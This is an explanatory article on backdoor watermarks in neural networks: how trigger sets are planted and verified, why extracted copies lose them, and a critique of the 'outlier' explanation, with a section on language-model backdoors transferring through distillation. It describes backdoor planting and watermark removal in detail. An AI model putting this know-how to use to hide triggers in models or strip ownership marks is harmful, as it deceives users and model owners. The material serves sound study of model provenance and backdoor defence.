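# Why backdoor watermarks are treated as outliers: separate trigger distributions and memorised labels

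## How a backdoor watermark is planted, checked and copied

A backdoor watermark is a set of secret inputs that the owner of a machine-learning model trains it to answer in a chosen, usually wrong, way. Large neural networks are expensive to train but as easy to copy as any other file. To help prove where a suspiciously similar model on someone else's website came from, the owner can send it the secret inputs and check whether it gives the chosen answers. Copies tend to lose the watermark, however. The usual explanation, the outlier account, is that the secret inputs lie outside the data the model is for, that the network memorises them in capacity it does not otherwise need, and that a copy trained only on ordinary data never learns them.

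### Classifiers, loss and spare capacity

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, gives each possible class a score between 0 and 1, and predicts the class with the highest score. The task distribution is the distribution of ordinary inputs the classifier is built for, paired with their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs used in much of this work, those inputs are pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

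Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to shrink a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The common choice, as Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain, is cross-entropy. For a single example with label $y$ it comes to

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y) = -\log f_\theta(x)_y$$

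where $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's score for class $y$. A score of 0.99 for the labelled class gives a loss of about 0.01, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An image whose label contradicts the rest of the data therefore starts with a large loss, and training keeps adjusting the parameters on its behalf until the network gives that label or runs out of room.

Modern networks have spare capacity. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) describes overparameterisation as having many more parameters than training examples. The larger CIFAR-10 classifier tested in *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) has about 21 million parameters for 50,000 training images. Networks of this size can fit even arbitrary labels, and *DAWN* treats watermarking as dependent on that surplus of parameters.

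The network has hidden layers between its input and its scores, and each one turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The list an image produces at a given layer is its representation at that layer, and images that the network handles alike tend to have similar representations. Szyller and colleagues, for instance, propose using a middle layer to recognise when someone has sent the same image twice with slight changes.

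### Mixing the triggers into training

Backdoors began as an attack in which someone tampers with training so that a model misbehaves when given a trigger. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses them to watermark a model for its owner. The paper defines a backdoor as a secret set of trigger inputs $T$ and a function that assigns each of them a wrong label. A model carries the backdoor if it misclassifies at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs and departs from the assigned labels on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trigger set.

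To get there, the owner trains on the ordinary data $D$ and the trigger set together. One can write the joint loss as a task loss plus a weighted trigger loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the triggers count. Many schemes set it implicitly, through how often each trigger appears. Adi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images in batches of 100 and added two trigger images to every batch, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.02. With 50,000 ordinary images and 100 triggers, each trigger appears about ten times as often as each ordinary image.

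Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, get a similar effect by duplicating triggers. They work mainly with a lightweight kind of classifier that stores one long vector per class, and use ordinary neural networks for comparison. In their main set-up, they repeat each of 50 triggers until the repeats number about 1% of the ordinary examples. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, set an explicit weight, but on the task loss, which they multiply by 50 on CIFAR-10 and by 15 on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. Unusually, they measure the trigger loss on a simulated copy of the model. A larger multiplier protects accuracy on the task but makes the watermark less likely to survive copying.

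Planting the watermark has little effect on accuracy. In experiments by Adi and colleagues, an unmarked CIFAR-10 network classified 93.42% of test images correctly, and a network trained from the start with the triggers classified 93.81% correctly. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 74.01% and 73.67%. The watermark success rate, the share of trigger inputs to which a model gives the owner's chosen label, rose from 7% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 1% to 100% on CIFAR-100. Adding the triggers after ordinary training worked equally well by these measures, but further training then removed the watermark more easily.

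### Three kinds of trigger set

Adi and colleagues use 100 abstract pictures as triggers, each with a class drawn at random. One of them, for example, is labelled "automobile". These are individually labelled triggers, meaning that no rule connects a picture to its label, so someone who learns half of the set knows nothing about the other half. The owner can test a suspect network only with the pictures used in training, because there is no trigger distribution from which to draw a new picture whose label the network should predict.

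With a pattern trigger, by contrast, the owner adds the same pattern to a number of task images and gives them all the same label. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed two versions, which Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. In the content version, the pattern is a visible mark, such as a piece of text, always in the same place. In the noise version, it is one fixed pattern of random noise. Jia and colleagues use a typical small example, a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit. A rule therefore connects input and label, and the owner can stamp the mark on a picture that the network has never seen. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025)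 accordingly defines verification on a separate test set of triggers.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a case between these two, in which the owner takes images from an unrelated domain and gives them all the same label. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of car pictures in the trigger set of an animal classifier. These pictures are as foreign to the task as abstract art, but because they share a label, it is unclear whether the network memorises each one separately or learns something closer to a rule that cars belong in that class.

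In-distribution triggers are ordinary task inputs or inputs built from them. The clearest example is DAWN, a scheme by Szyller and colleagues that leaves the owner's model unchanged. It sits in front of a model that customers query over the internet and returns wrong answers to under 0.5% of each customer's queries. A keyed hash, a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret key, decides which queries get a wrong answer and how to shuffle their class scores. The same query always gets the same reply, so a customer learns nothing by repeating it. A customer who trains a model on the replies unknowingly plants the watermark in it. The owner cannot choose what customers send, so these triggers are only as in-distribution as the queries. In the main robustness experiments, the queries were the task's own training images.

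DAWN's triggers, like the abstract pictures, each have an arbitrary label, but the inputs themselves are ordinary. Where an input comes from is separate from whether a rule predicts its label, and the word "outlier" makes the two easy to confuse.

### Checking a suspect model

To test a suspect, the owner sends it the trigger inputs, counts the matches and asks how likely an unrelated model would be to do as well. Poursiami and colleagues set the calculation out for triggers with random labels. Suppose there are ten classes and 50 triggers. An unrelated model matches any one trigger with probability 1/10, whatever its habits on strange pictures, because the owner drew the label without regard to it. On average it will match 5 of the 50. The probability that it matches $M$ or more is

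$$p=\sum_{j=M}^{50}\binom{50}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{50-j}$$

Say the suspect matches 12, a watermark success rate of 24%. The sum comes to about 0.003, so an unrelated model would do this well roughly once in 300 attempts. Twelve matches are enough for an owner who accepts a 1% risk of a false accusation, which requires 11, but not for one who accepts only a 0.1% risk, which requires 14. Poursiami and colleagues checked the formula with 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not carry the watermark being tested. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the 1% test raised a false alarm in 0.925% of trials, compared with a calculated rate of 0.935%.

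Few trigger matches are needed to identify a copy, and the number falls as the number of classes grows. With 26 classes, 7 matches out of 50 pass the 1% test. A copy can therefore forget three quarters of its triggers and still be traced to its source. A report that a watermark "disappeared" may mean either that its success rate fell or that it no longer works as evidence.

The owner must also fix the trigger set in advance, because anyone can query a finished model on arbitrary pictures, write down the answers and present the list as a watermark. Adi and colleagues guard against this by having the owner publish a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that nobody can alter, before any dispute arises.

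The formula assumes that the labels are independent, which is false when all triggers share one label. A model that labels every noisy picture "frog" will match all of the triggers or none. Lukas and colleagues therefore measured chance matches directly. For each scheme, they generated 100 trigger sets of 100 inputs and tried them on unmarked models, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes. They then fitted a threshold that an unmarked model should exceed only 5% of the time.

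| Scheme | Trigger inputs | Labels | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | abstract pictures | random for each | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, unrelated | pictures from another domain | one shared | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, content | task images with a fixed mark | one shared | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise | task images with fixed noise | one shared | 48.7% | 2.3% |
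| DAWN, Szyller and colleagues | a customer's own queries | random for each | 16.4% | 0.6% |

For the abstract pictures, the unrelated images and DAWN, the thresholds are close to what the binomial formula gives for 100 triggers. The content threshold is lower, presumably because a truck with a small white square still looks like a truck, so an unmarked model will rarely call it anything else. The high threshold for noise on CIFAR-10 probably reflects the all-or-none problem, although Lukas and colleagues add that it varies with the scheme's settings and that they list the largest value. A success rate of 40% would be strong evidence of copying if the triggers were abstract pictures, but weak evidence if they were noise.

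### Parameters, fine-tuning and extraction

There is more than one way to copy a model. The crudest is to take its parameters. This copy computes the same function as the original, so it gives the same answers to the triggers.

Fine-tuning starts from those parameters and continues training on other data. A thief may do it to remove the mark, but Ngo and colleagues point out that legitimate customers also routinely fine-tune models to suit their own needs. The mark starts at full strength, and the new training may or may not weaken it. Adi and colleagues found that it mostly survived. After they fine-tuned a marked CIFAR-10 network on STL-10, another image collection, the network still gave the chosen label to 72% of the triggers. They kept the original output layer for this test because a network with new classes can no longer give the old labels. Lukas and colleagues tested a wider range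 of methods that alter a stolen model's parameters, and found that every mark in the table was removed by at least one of them.

Model extraction needs no access to the original model's parameters. The copier collects inputs, sends them to the original model, records the outputs and trains a new network on the resulting pairs. The outputs may be bare labels or "soft" labels, which give the score for every class and so carry more information. The inputs may come from the task distribution, another image collection or a program that synthesises them.

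Extraction borrows from distillation, a technique for compressing a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student". The student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores, typically by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the training inputs. Mei and colleagues distinguish extraction from distillation by purpose and by data. In their distillation experiments the student also sees the correct labels, whereas the extracted copy learns only from the original's answers.

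A fine-tuned copy inherits parameters that already produce the trigger responses. An extracted copy usually starts from random parameters, so unless the copier happens to send a trigger, the mark can reach it only through the original's answers to other inputs. Marks are lost most often in extraction. Lukas and colleagues judged it the most effective kind of removal against most of the schemes they tried. Poursiami and colleagues used the same triggers to test further training and extraction. The mark passed verification after further training in two of their three lightweight classifiers, but it did not pass after extraction in any of their models, including the neural networks. Some copies made with synthetic queries do keep the mark. DAWN's mark is designed to survive extraction, because its triggers are among the copier's own queries and the new network trains on them directly.

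## The argument that trigger inputs are outliers

An extracted copy can perform the task well and still have lost almost all of the watermark. The standard explanation comes from Jia and colleagues, who posted it in 2020 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. The usual kind of watermark, they argue, makes a model "overfit to outlier input-output pairs". The full argument has five claims:

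1. Trigger inputs lie outside the task distribution.
2. The network has more capacity than the task needs, and the triggers take up some of the surplus.
3. The network memorises the triggers and does not learn them as features that generalise.
4. It answers them with different neurons from those it uses for the task.
5. A copy trained only on task inputs therefore does not inherit the watermark.

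In its strongest form, the argument is that training on task data determines how a network answers ordinary inputs but not how it answers anything else, so the owner can add a few odd inputs with chosen labels. A large network has the capacity to learn both, and because the odd inputs have nothing in common with the task, nothing in training pushes the network to use the same parts for both responses. Someone who copies the network using only ordinary inputs therefore gets answers that contain no trace of the trigger response. The copy also starts from its own random parameters, so it has no other source from which to learn that response.

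An outlier in this sense can look normal. A handwritten 1 with a small white square in the corner is still plainly a 1. But before planting similar marks in MNIST digits for *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) checked that the bottom right corner of the ordinary images is always dark. A digit with a bright bottom right corner therefore never appears in the ordinary data.

Jia and colleagues add that a watermark reduces accuracy only slightly for the same reason that it is easily lost. Because the trigger response is unrelated to the task, it does not disturb the task, and a copy that learns the task learns nothing about the triggers. One cause explains both facts, which is perhaps the most attractive feature of the account. On its own, though, the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of separation, because a network that had learned one extra feature, and recognised it with the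 same neurons as everything else, might lose just as little.

Several of the claims had appeared earlier. Szyller and colleagues relied on surplus parameters when they designed DAWN. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) inferred that networks have spare capacity just from the fact that backdoors work. The idea that triggers have their own neurons goes back to *BadNets*. The account is still current. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) name the independence of the task and watermark distributions as the root cause of watermark loss, and Poursiami and colleagues describe the loss as a structural property of off-distribution triggers.

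### A watermark in a network of three neurons

Jia and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network small enough to work through by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both non-negative in ordinary data. The network's task is to output 1 if $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. To carry the watermark, it must also output 1 whenever $x_2=-1$, regardless of $x_1$.

The marked network has three hidden neurons. Each applies the function $R(z)=\max(0,z)$, known as a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds up the weighted results and applies the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

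$$f(x)=\sigma\big(R(x_1)+2R(x_2)-R(x_2+2)+1\big)$$

A positive sum gives a score above 0.5, so the answer is 1. On ordinary inputs the sum simplifies to $x_1+x_2-1$, which is the task rule. When $x_2=-1$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1, so the sum is $R(x_1)$ and the answer is 1 for any positive $x_1$.

A copy trained on ordinary inputs alone comes out as $\sigma(0.96x_1+1.08x_2-1)$ on those inputs, which is very nearly the same function. One ordinary input and one trigger are enough to show where the two networks part:

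| Input | Answer under the task rule | Marked network: sum and score | Copy: sum and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6), ordinary | 1 | 0.30, 0.574 | 0.32, 0.579 |
| (0.3, −1), trigger | 0 | 0.30, 0.574 | −0.71, 0.329 |

The marked network gives both inputs exactly the same score. The copy agrees with it on the ordinary input but answers 0 to the trigger. (The copy's sum for the trigger assumes that $x_2$ passes through a ReLU, as in the original, so that it contributes $R(-1)=0$. Extending the straight line to $x_2=-1$ instead would give −1.79, and the answer would still be 0.)

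A little algebra shows why the mark disappears. Keep the three hidden neurons, give them output weights of $1$, $1+t$ and $-t$, and set the constant term to $2t-1$. For an ordinary input the sum is

$$x_1+(1+t)x_2-t(x_2+2)+2t-1=x_1+x_2-1$$

and $t$ has cancelled out. For a trigger the sum is $x_1+t-1$, which very much depends on $t$. The marked network has $t=1$. Any other value would perform the task equally well, but the trigger (0.3, −1) gets the answer 1 only if $t$ is above 0.7. In this family of networks, the spare capacity of claim 2 amounts to a single number, and the owner has used it to store the watermark.

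A copier cannot determine the original's value of $t$ from ordinary data. If the copy has the same hidden neurons, starts with all its output weights at zero and learns by gradient descent to reproduce the original's scores on ordinary inputs, it ends at $t=1/6$. The trigger (0.3, −1) then gets a sum of −0.53 and the answer 0. A copy that starts from the original's parameters already has $t=1$ and gives the same scores as the original, so training on those scores does not change it. The example explains why a mark can survive further training but disappear in extraction.

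Adi and colleagues assume in their formal definitions that a model picks a label at random for any input that has no true label. The example suggests a weaker assumption, that task data do not determine the label a model gives a trigger, but the copier's choice of network and starting point may make some labels more likely than others.

### The neurons in the example are shared

The example does not support claim 4, although it is meant to support the whole argument. None of its three neurons is specific to the watermark. The first outputs $x_1$ on both ordinary inputs and triggers. The second is active only on ordinary inputs. The third is shared, and outputs at least 2 on any ordinary input and exactly 1 on a trigger. Its weight is negative, so the lower output raises the sum and produces the watermark answer. The copy still loses the watermark, so a watermark can be lost in copying even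 when it has no separate neurons.

Jia and colleagues write that the watermark data update only the third neuron. This is not quite right either. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on an output weight is the network's score minus the label, multiplied by the output of the neuron in question. At the marked network's parameters, the two inputs in the table, both with label 1, give:

| Training example | First neuron's weight | Second neuron's weight | Third neuron's weight | Constant term |
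|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6), ordinary | −0.30 | −0.26 | −1.11 | −0.43 |
| (0.3, −1), trigger | −0.13 | 0 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The trigger also updates the first neuron, because $x_1$ is positive. In general, the trigger's gradient on the first neuron is $x_1$ times its gradient on the third, so the statement holds only when $x_1$ is zero. The ordinary example also updates the third neuron, more than twice as strongly as the trigger.

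The two kinds of data are separated by one direction in parameter space, the direction in which $t$ increases. Raising $t$ by one changes the three output weights and the constant term by $(0,1,-1,2)$. An ordinary example's gradient is a multiple of $(x_1,\,x_2,\,x_2+2,\,1)$, and the dot product of the two vectors is $x_2-(x_2+2)+2=0$, so ordinary examples never push the output weights in that direction. Triggers do, because a trigger's gradient is a multiple of $(x_1,0,1,1)$, for which the dot product is 1. The watermark is therefore stored in a combination of weights that training on the task doesn't change, although the task also uses every weight in that combination.

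Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers, which have no hidden neurons at all. Such a classifier has one weight vector $w$ and chooses between two classes by the sign of $w\cdot x$. Suppose that inputs have $d$ dimensions but ordinary data vary in only $s$ of them. The trigger is a fixed vector $\eta$, perpendicular to all ordinary data, which the owner adds to an input. If we add a multiple of it to the weights, then for any ordinary $x$

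$$(w+c\,\eta)\cdot x=w\cdot x,\qquad (w+c\,\eta)\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot(x+\eta)+c\,\|\eta\|^2$$

Ordinary inputs keep exactly the same scores, while a large enough $c$ moves the marked inputs to the chosen class. Manoj and Blum show that, given enough ordinary and marked examples, minimising the training error will very probably find a classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs and assigns marked inputs to the chosen class. A copy trained on ordinary inputs learns nothing about $\eta$, because the gradients of a linear classifier are multiples of its inputs.

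This is the clearest form of the outlier account, and here it is proved. But the classifier has learned one direction that works for every marked input, including ones it has never seen, without memorising anything. Claim 5 can therefore hold without claim 3, just as it can hold without claim 4.

Something similar seems to happen with real data. In the lightweight classifiers that Poursiami and colleagues tested, the same class vectors store the associations for both the task and the triggers. Further training on task data turned the vectors of one classifier by an average of 8 to 24 degrees, depending on the dataset, but the classifier still gave the owner's label to at least 42 of the 50 triggers. Poursiami and colleagues explain that such training moves the vectors along directions that task inputs span, and that the triggers are nearly perpendicular to these directions. Copies of the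 same classifier made from scratch agreed with the original on 88% to 94% of ordinary inputs but gave the triggers the owner's label at about the rate of chance.

### A map of 32 neurons

Jia and colleagues also looked for separate neurons directly. They trained an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, using their three-by-three white square as the trigger, and mapped how often each neuron became active on ordinary digits and on marked ones. The two kinds of input activated different neurons, which they took as confirmation that the network had in effect split into two smaller models, one for the task and one for the watermark. They got the same result with a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

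Other researchers have produced similar visualisations. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign detector whose backdoor was triggered by a small sticker on the sign. They found three groups of neurons that were "activated if and only if the backdoor is present". Yang and colleagues drew a heatmap for the abstract pictures that Adi and colleagues use as triggers, and reported that these triggers and ordinary inputs activated disjoint sets of neurons.

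These observations matter, but a frequency map records only whether a neuron's output is above zero, not how far above. For the three-neuron network, it would show the first and third neurons active on every trigger and every ordinary input with positive $x_1$, and the second active only on ordinary ones. It would not show the drop in the third neuron's output, which produces the watermark answer. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that a network with ReLU neurons can encode a trigger in how strongly a neuron fires, or by suppressing neurons that ordinary inputs activate. They also showed that one can deliberately train a network to handle ordinary and triggered inputs with the same neurons, so a backdoor does not need separation to work.

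A map also does not show which neurons matter, because finding that out requires switching a neuron off and seeing what changes. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in several image classifiers, including one for MNIST. How selectively a neuron responded to particular classes poorly predicted how much damage removing it did. In their CIFAR-10 networks, more selective neurons tended, if anything, to matter less. They studied classes, not triggers, but a neuron that fires only for triggers is an extreme case of selectivity, so its importance needs the same kind of test.

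Any narrow group of images, such as all the sevens, will activate a different mix of neurons than the whole dataset does, so the fair comparison is between the same digits with and without the square.

In a network with one hidden layer, even that comparison can mislead. If black pixels count as 0 and white as 1, adding the square to a digit with a dark corner changes the output of neuron $j$ from $R(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$ to

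$$R(w_j\cdot x+b_j+s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the sum of the neuron's nine weights for the corner pixels. The square therefore shifts each neuron's input by a fixed amount, whatever the digit. To override the evidence of the digit itself, at least some of these shifts must be large, and large shifts turn some neurons on and others off. The map will then look quite different for marked digits even if every neuron also works for the task.

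The spare capacity may lie in the $9\times32=288$ first-layer weights attached to the nine pixels. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, so if these pixels are black in every ordinary image, task data never change the weights, and the owner can write the watermark there. In a copy trained on ordinary digits, these weights keep their random initial values, so the watermark would be lost even if the task and trigger shared all 32 neurons.

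Spare capacity also depends on more than size. A network with 784 input pixels, 32 hidden neurons and ten classes has 25,450 parameters, fewer than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. It is not overparameterised by the usual definition, but it still learned the trigger. Doing so requires some parameters that the task leaves free, and a fairly small network may have those.

One result in *Fine-Pruning* makes the maps harder to interpret. Gradient descent does not update a neuron that no training input activates. Neurons activated only by triggers should therefore survive further training on ordinary data, which should make a separate watermark especially durable in a fine-tuned copy. *Fine-Pruning* reports roughly this for a traffic-sign backdoor, whose success rate fell only from 99% to 92%. But in a face-recognition network, where the map of average activations showed backdoor neurons clearly,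 further training on ordinary images reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Either those neurons were more active on ordinary inputs than their averages suggested, or the backdoor also depended on parts of the network used for the ordinary task.

### What would refute each claim

Claim 5, the argument's conclusion, does not depend on all the premises. The worked examples show that it can hold without separate neurons and without memorisation. It can probably hold without claim 1 too. Suppose the owner labels an ordinary photograph of a truck "frog". If a copier never sends that photograph but sends plenty of other truck photographs, the copy will most likely classify it as a truck. Claim 5 seems to depend mainly on two conditions. The watermark must barely change the original's answers to the copier's queries, and the copy must start from its own parameters.

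The five claims therefore need separate tests, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the next.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Triggers lie outside the task distribution | Trigger inputs that also turn up in ordinary data |
| 2. They use surplus capacity | A network with no room to spare for the task that takes on the triggers without losing accuracy |
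| 3. The network memorises them | The chosen label on trigger inputs that the network never saw in training |
| 4. They have their own neurons | A trigger response that fails when the neurons used for the task are switched off, or survives when its supposed own neurons are |
| 5. A copy does not inherit the mark | A copy with its own random starting parameters, trained without any triggers, that matches more of them than unrelated models do |

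Some of these tests already count against the account for particular kinds of trigger. DAWN's triggers are the customer's own queries, so claim 1 fails whenever those are ordinary task inputs. Claim 3 is doubtful for pattern triggers. The MNIST networks of Gu and colleagues gave the chosen label to more than 99% of marked digits not seen in training, which is hard to describe as recalling individual examples. The same test cannot be run on abstract pictures with random labels.

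One of their attacks is also evidence against a strict version of claim 4. It relabelled every marked digit as the next digit up, so that a marked 3 became a 4. Gu and colleagues note that one could build this from two complete classifiers and a detector that switches between them, but a single ordinary network learned it with an average error of 0.56% on marked images. To output the next digit, the network must still identify the original digit. It seems unlikely to use a second set of digit recognisers for this, though only switching neurons off would settle the question.

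Claim 2 is the hardest to refute. Liu and colleagues are right that a network that learns both the task and a backdoor must have had room for both, but that would be true wherever in the network the backdoor was stored. The claim is informative only if it means that the trigger response occupies capacity that the task does not use.

The loss in extraction (claim 5) is often partial. Ngo and colleagues used the method of Adi and colleagues to plant triggers in one type of network, and extracted copies kept from none to about a fifth of them, depending on the kind of trigger. Whether a fifth counts against the claim depends on how many triggers an unrelated model would match.

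The condition about starting parameters matters in practice because many language models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a language model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then had it write 90,000 number sequences and trained a second model, starting from the same base, to match the first one's probabilities for each next token in those sequences. The second model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. The sequences contained no names and no French, so some trace of the backdoor must have been present in the first model's answers to unrelated prompts.

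This does not always happen. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor that made a model refuse requests did not pass to a second model through unrelated data. The paper's explanation, much like the outlier account's, is that a rule that applies only when a rare trigger is present does not change the model's other answers. But the French backdoor was also conditional, and it did pass in part. The effect of a watermark on a model's ordinary answers therefore needs to be measured in each case, even when the triggers are very different from the task's inputs.

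## What it means for two input distributions to be disjoint

Researchers mean different things by Claim 1, although it looks like the easiest of the five to check. Jia and colleagues count a handwritten 1 with a white square as an in-distribution trigger because it starts as a task image. They reserve "out-of-distribution" for triggers that start from another dataset, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. Later in the same paper, however, they treat the 1 with a square as an outlier because it shares "(nearly) no common features" with ordinary digits.

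*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2026) draws the boundary differently. It classes task images with a logo as out-of-distribution, but the triggers of Jia and colleagues, which are often task images with a square, as in-distribution. Part of the difficulty is that "outside the distribution" can refer to a distribution's support, its density, or distance in a network's representation.

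### Support, density and distance

Let $P$ be the distribution of task inputs and $Q$ the distribution of trigger inputs. The support of $P$ is, roughly, the set of inputs that $P$ can produce. For present purposes, the two supports are disjoint if some set $A$ contains practically every trigger and practically no task input:

$$Q(A)=1,\qquad P(A)=0$$

Anyone who knew $A$ could tell triggers from task inputs without error. The condition either holds or fails, and it does not depend on how far apart the inputs are.

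Two distributions can be disjoint even when their images are close together, as happens with a faint trigger. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), the attacker multiplies the brightness of the trigger pattern by a number $\alpha$. Suppose the pattern is a white square of three by three pixels, in a corner where ordinary images are perfectly black. Any $\alpha$ above zero then takes the image out of the support of the ordinary distribution, even if nobody can see the square. But the marked image is only $\sqrt{9\alpha^2}=3\alpha$ away from the original, on a scale where white is 1. The paper notes that a fainter trigger needs more training examples. Distance can explain this, because fainter pixels produce smaller gradients on the weights attached to them, but disjointness cannot, because it is the same at every $\alpha$ above zero.

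Low density is a matter of degree. The density $p(x)$ measures how much probability $P$ places near $x$ per unit of volume. Low density is often a more realistic condition than disjoint supports, because camera noise could produce almost any digital image, so few images have a probability of exactly zero. The same 2023 paper puts its square in the bottom right corner because that area is background in most images, which is enough to give images with the square low density but not to make the supports disjoint.

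When inputs have many dimensions, an input can have high density and still be unusual. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each were an independent standard normal variable, the density would be highest at the all-zero image, a flat grey picture, where it would be about $e^{1536}$ times higher than at a typical sample. Yet the distribution would practically never produce anything resembling that image.

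Distance in a representation depends on the network as well as on the inputs. If $h_l(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at layer $l$, a common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos\big(h_l(x),h_l(x')\big)=\frac{h_l(x)\cdot h_l(x')}{\|h_l(x)\|\,\|h_l(x')\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two representations is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the same pair of images, it can differ between two networks, and it changes as a network is trained. DeepSigns, a watermarking scheme that Hu and colleagues discuss, combines density with representation by drawing its evidence from low-density regions of a network's representation.

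### Four triggers compared

| Trigger | Support | Density under the task | Distance in a representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract picture | Disjoint for practical purposes | Probably very low | Depends on the network |
| Digit with a white square | Disjoint if the corner is always dark | Low or zero | Small in raw pixels, possibly large after training |
| Rotated task image | Depends on the object and the angle | Depends on the object and the angle | Depends on whether training included rotations |
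| Relabelled task image | Inside the task's support | Ordinary | Small, unless training on the wrong label increases it |

The abstract picture fits claim 1 best. MPAI, a standards organisation, gives an example in which an unmarked CIFAR-10 network classified an unrelated picture as "frog" with 10% confidence. The highest of ten class scores cannot be below 10%, so the network scored all the classes about equally. The marked network classified the same picture as "truck" with 97% confidence. In this example, training on the original task had not settled the picture's label, although a network can also be confident about a picture unlike anything it was trained on.

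A digit with a white square is much closer to the task's ordinary images than you would expect from the word "outlier". It shares 775 of its 784 pixels with the unmarked digit. As a vector of pixel values, a typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9.4, and the square adds a perpendicular vector of length 3, so the cosine similarity between the two versions is about 0.95. If the two versions share almost no features, those must be features inside a trained network.

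It is harder to say whether rotated images are disjoint from ordinary data. An upside-down truck is probably outside the support of CIFAR-10, and a truck turned by 30 degrees may have blank corners that no ordinary photograph has. But a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, an ordinary input with a different correct label. If the owner's training routine rotates images at random, rotated trucks are ordinary training inputs too. Hu and colleagues call their rotated images in-distribution because they make them from training images, but rotating a training image may still produce one that ordinary data would never contain.

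A relabelled task image, say a photograph of a truck with the label "frog", is the clearest exception to claim 1. Only the combination of input and label is unusual. The probability of a pair factors as

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

and for this pair the first factor is ordinary while the second is close to zero. When Jia and colleagues write of outlier input-output pairs, the phrase covers the relabelled truck, but claim 1 concerns inputs and does not. The truck also has a correct label, whereas Shafieinejad and colleagues assume in their formal treatment that the true label of a trigger is undefined.

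### What disjoint supports prove

Hu and colleagues turn claim 1 into a theorem using mutual information. For two random quantities $U$ and $V$, this is

$$I(U;V)=H(V)-H(V\mid U)$$

where $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about $V$ and $H(V\mid U)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen $U$. If $V$ is one of ten equally likely labels, $H(V)$ is about 3.32 bits. The mutual information is then 3.32 bits if $U$ determines the label and zero if $U$ is irrelevant to it.

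Let $S(x)$ be the network's full list of class scores for input $x$. For a task input $X$ with correct label $Y$, $I(S(X);Y)$ measures what the scores reveal about the correct label. For a trigger $X_w$ with the owner's label $Y_w$, $I(S(X_w);Y_w)$ measures what they reveal about the watermark. Someone who wants to erase the watermark without damaging the model faces the problem

$$\min_S\; I(S(X_w);Y_w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(S(X);Y)\ge\gamma\, I(X;Y)$$

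with $\gamma$ close to 1. Proposition 2 in the paper is that if the supports of $X$ and $X_w$ are disjoint, this problem has a perfect solution: some $S$ maximises the task information and has $I(S(X_w);Y_w)=0$.

To sketch a proof, let $A$ be the set that contains the triggers and no task inputs. Outside $A$, let $S(x)$ list the true probability of each class given $x$, which preserves all the information $x$ carries about its label. Inside $A$, let $S(x)$ be one fixed list, such as 10% for every class. Task inputs never fall in $A$, so the task information is as high as possible. Every trigger gets the same scores, so the scores carry no information about which label the owner chose.

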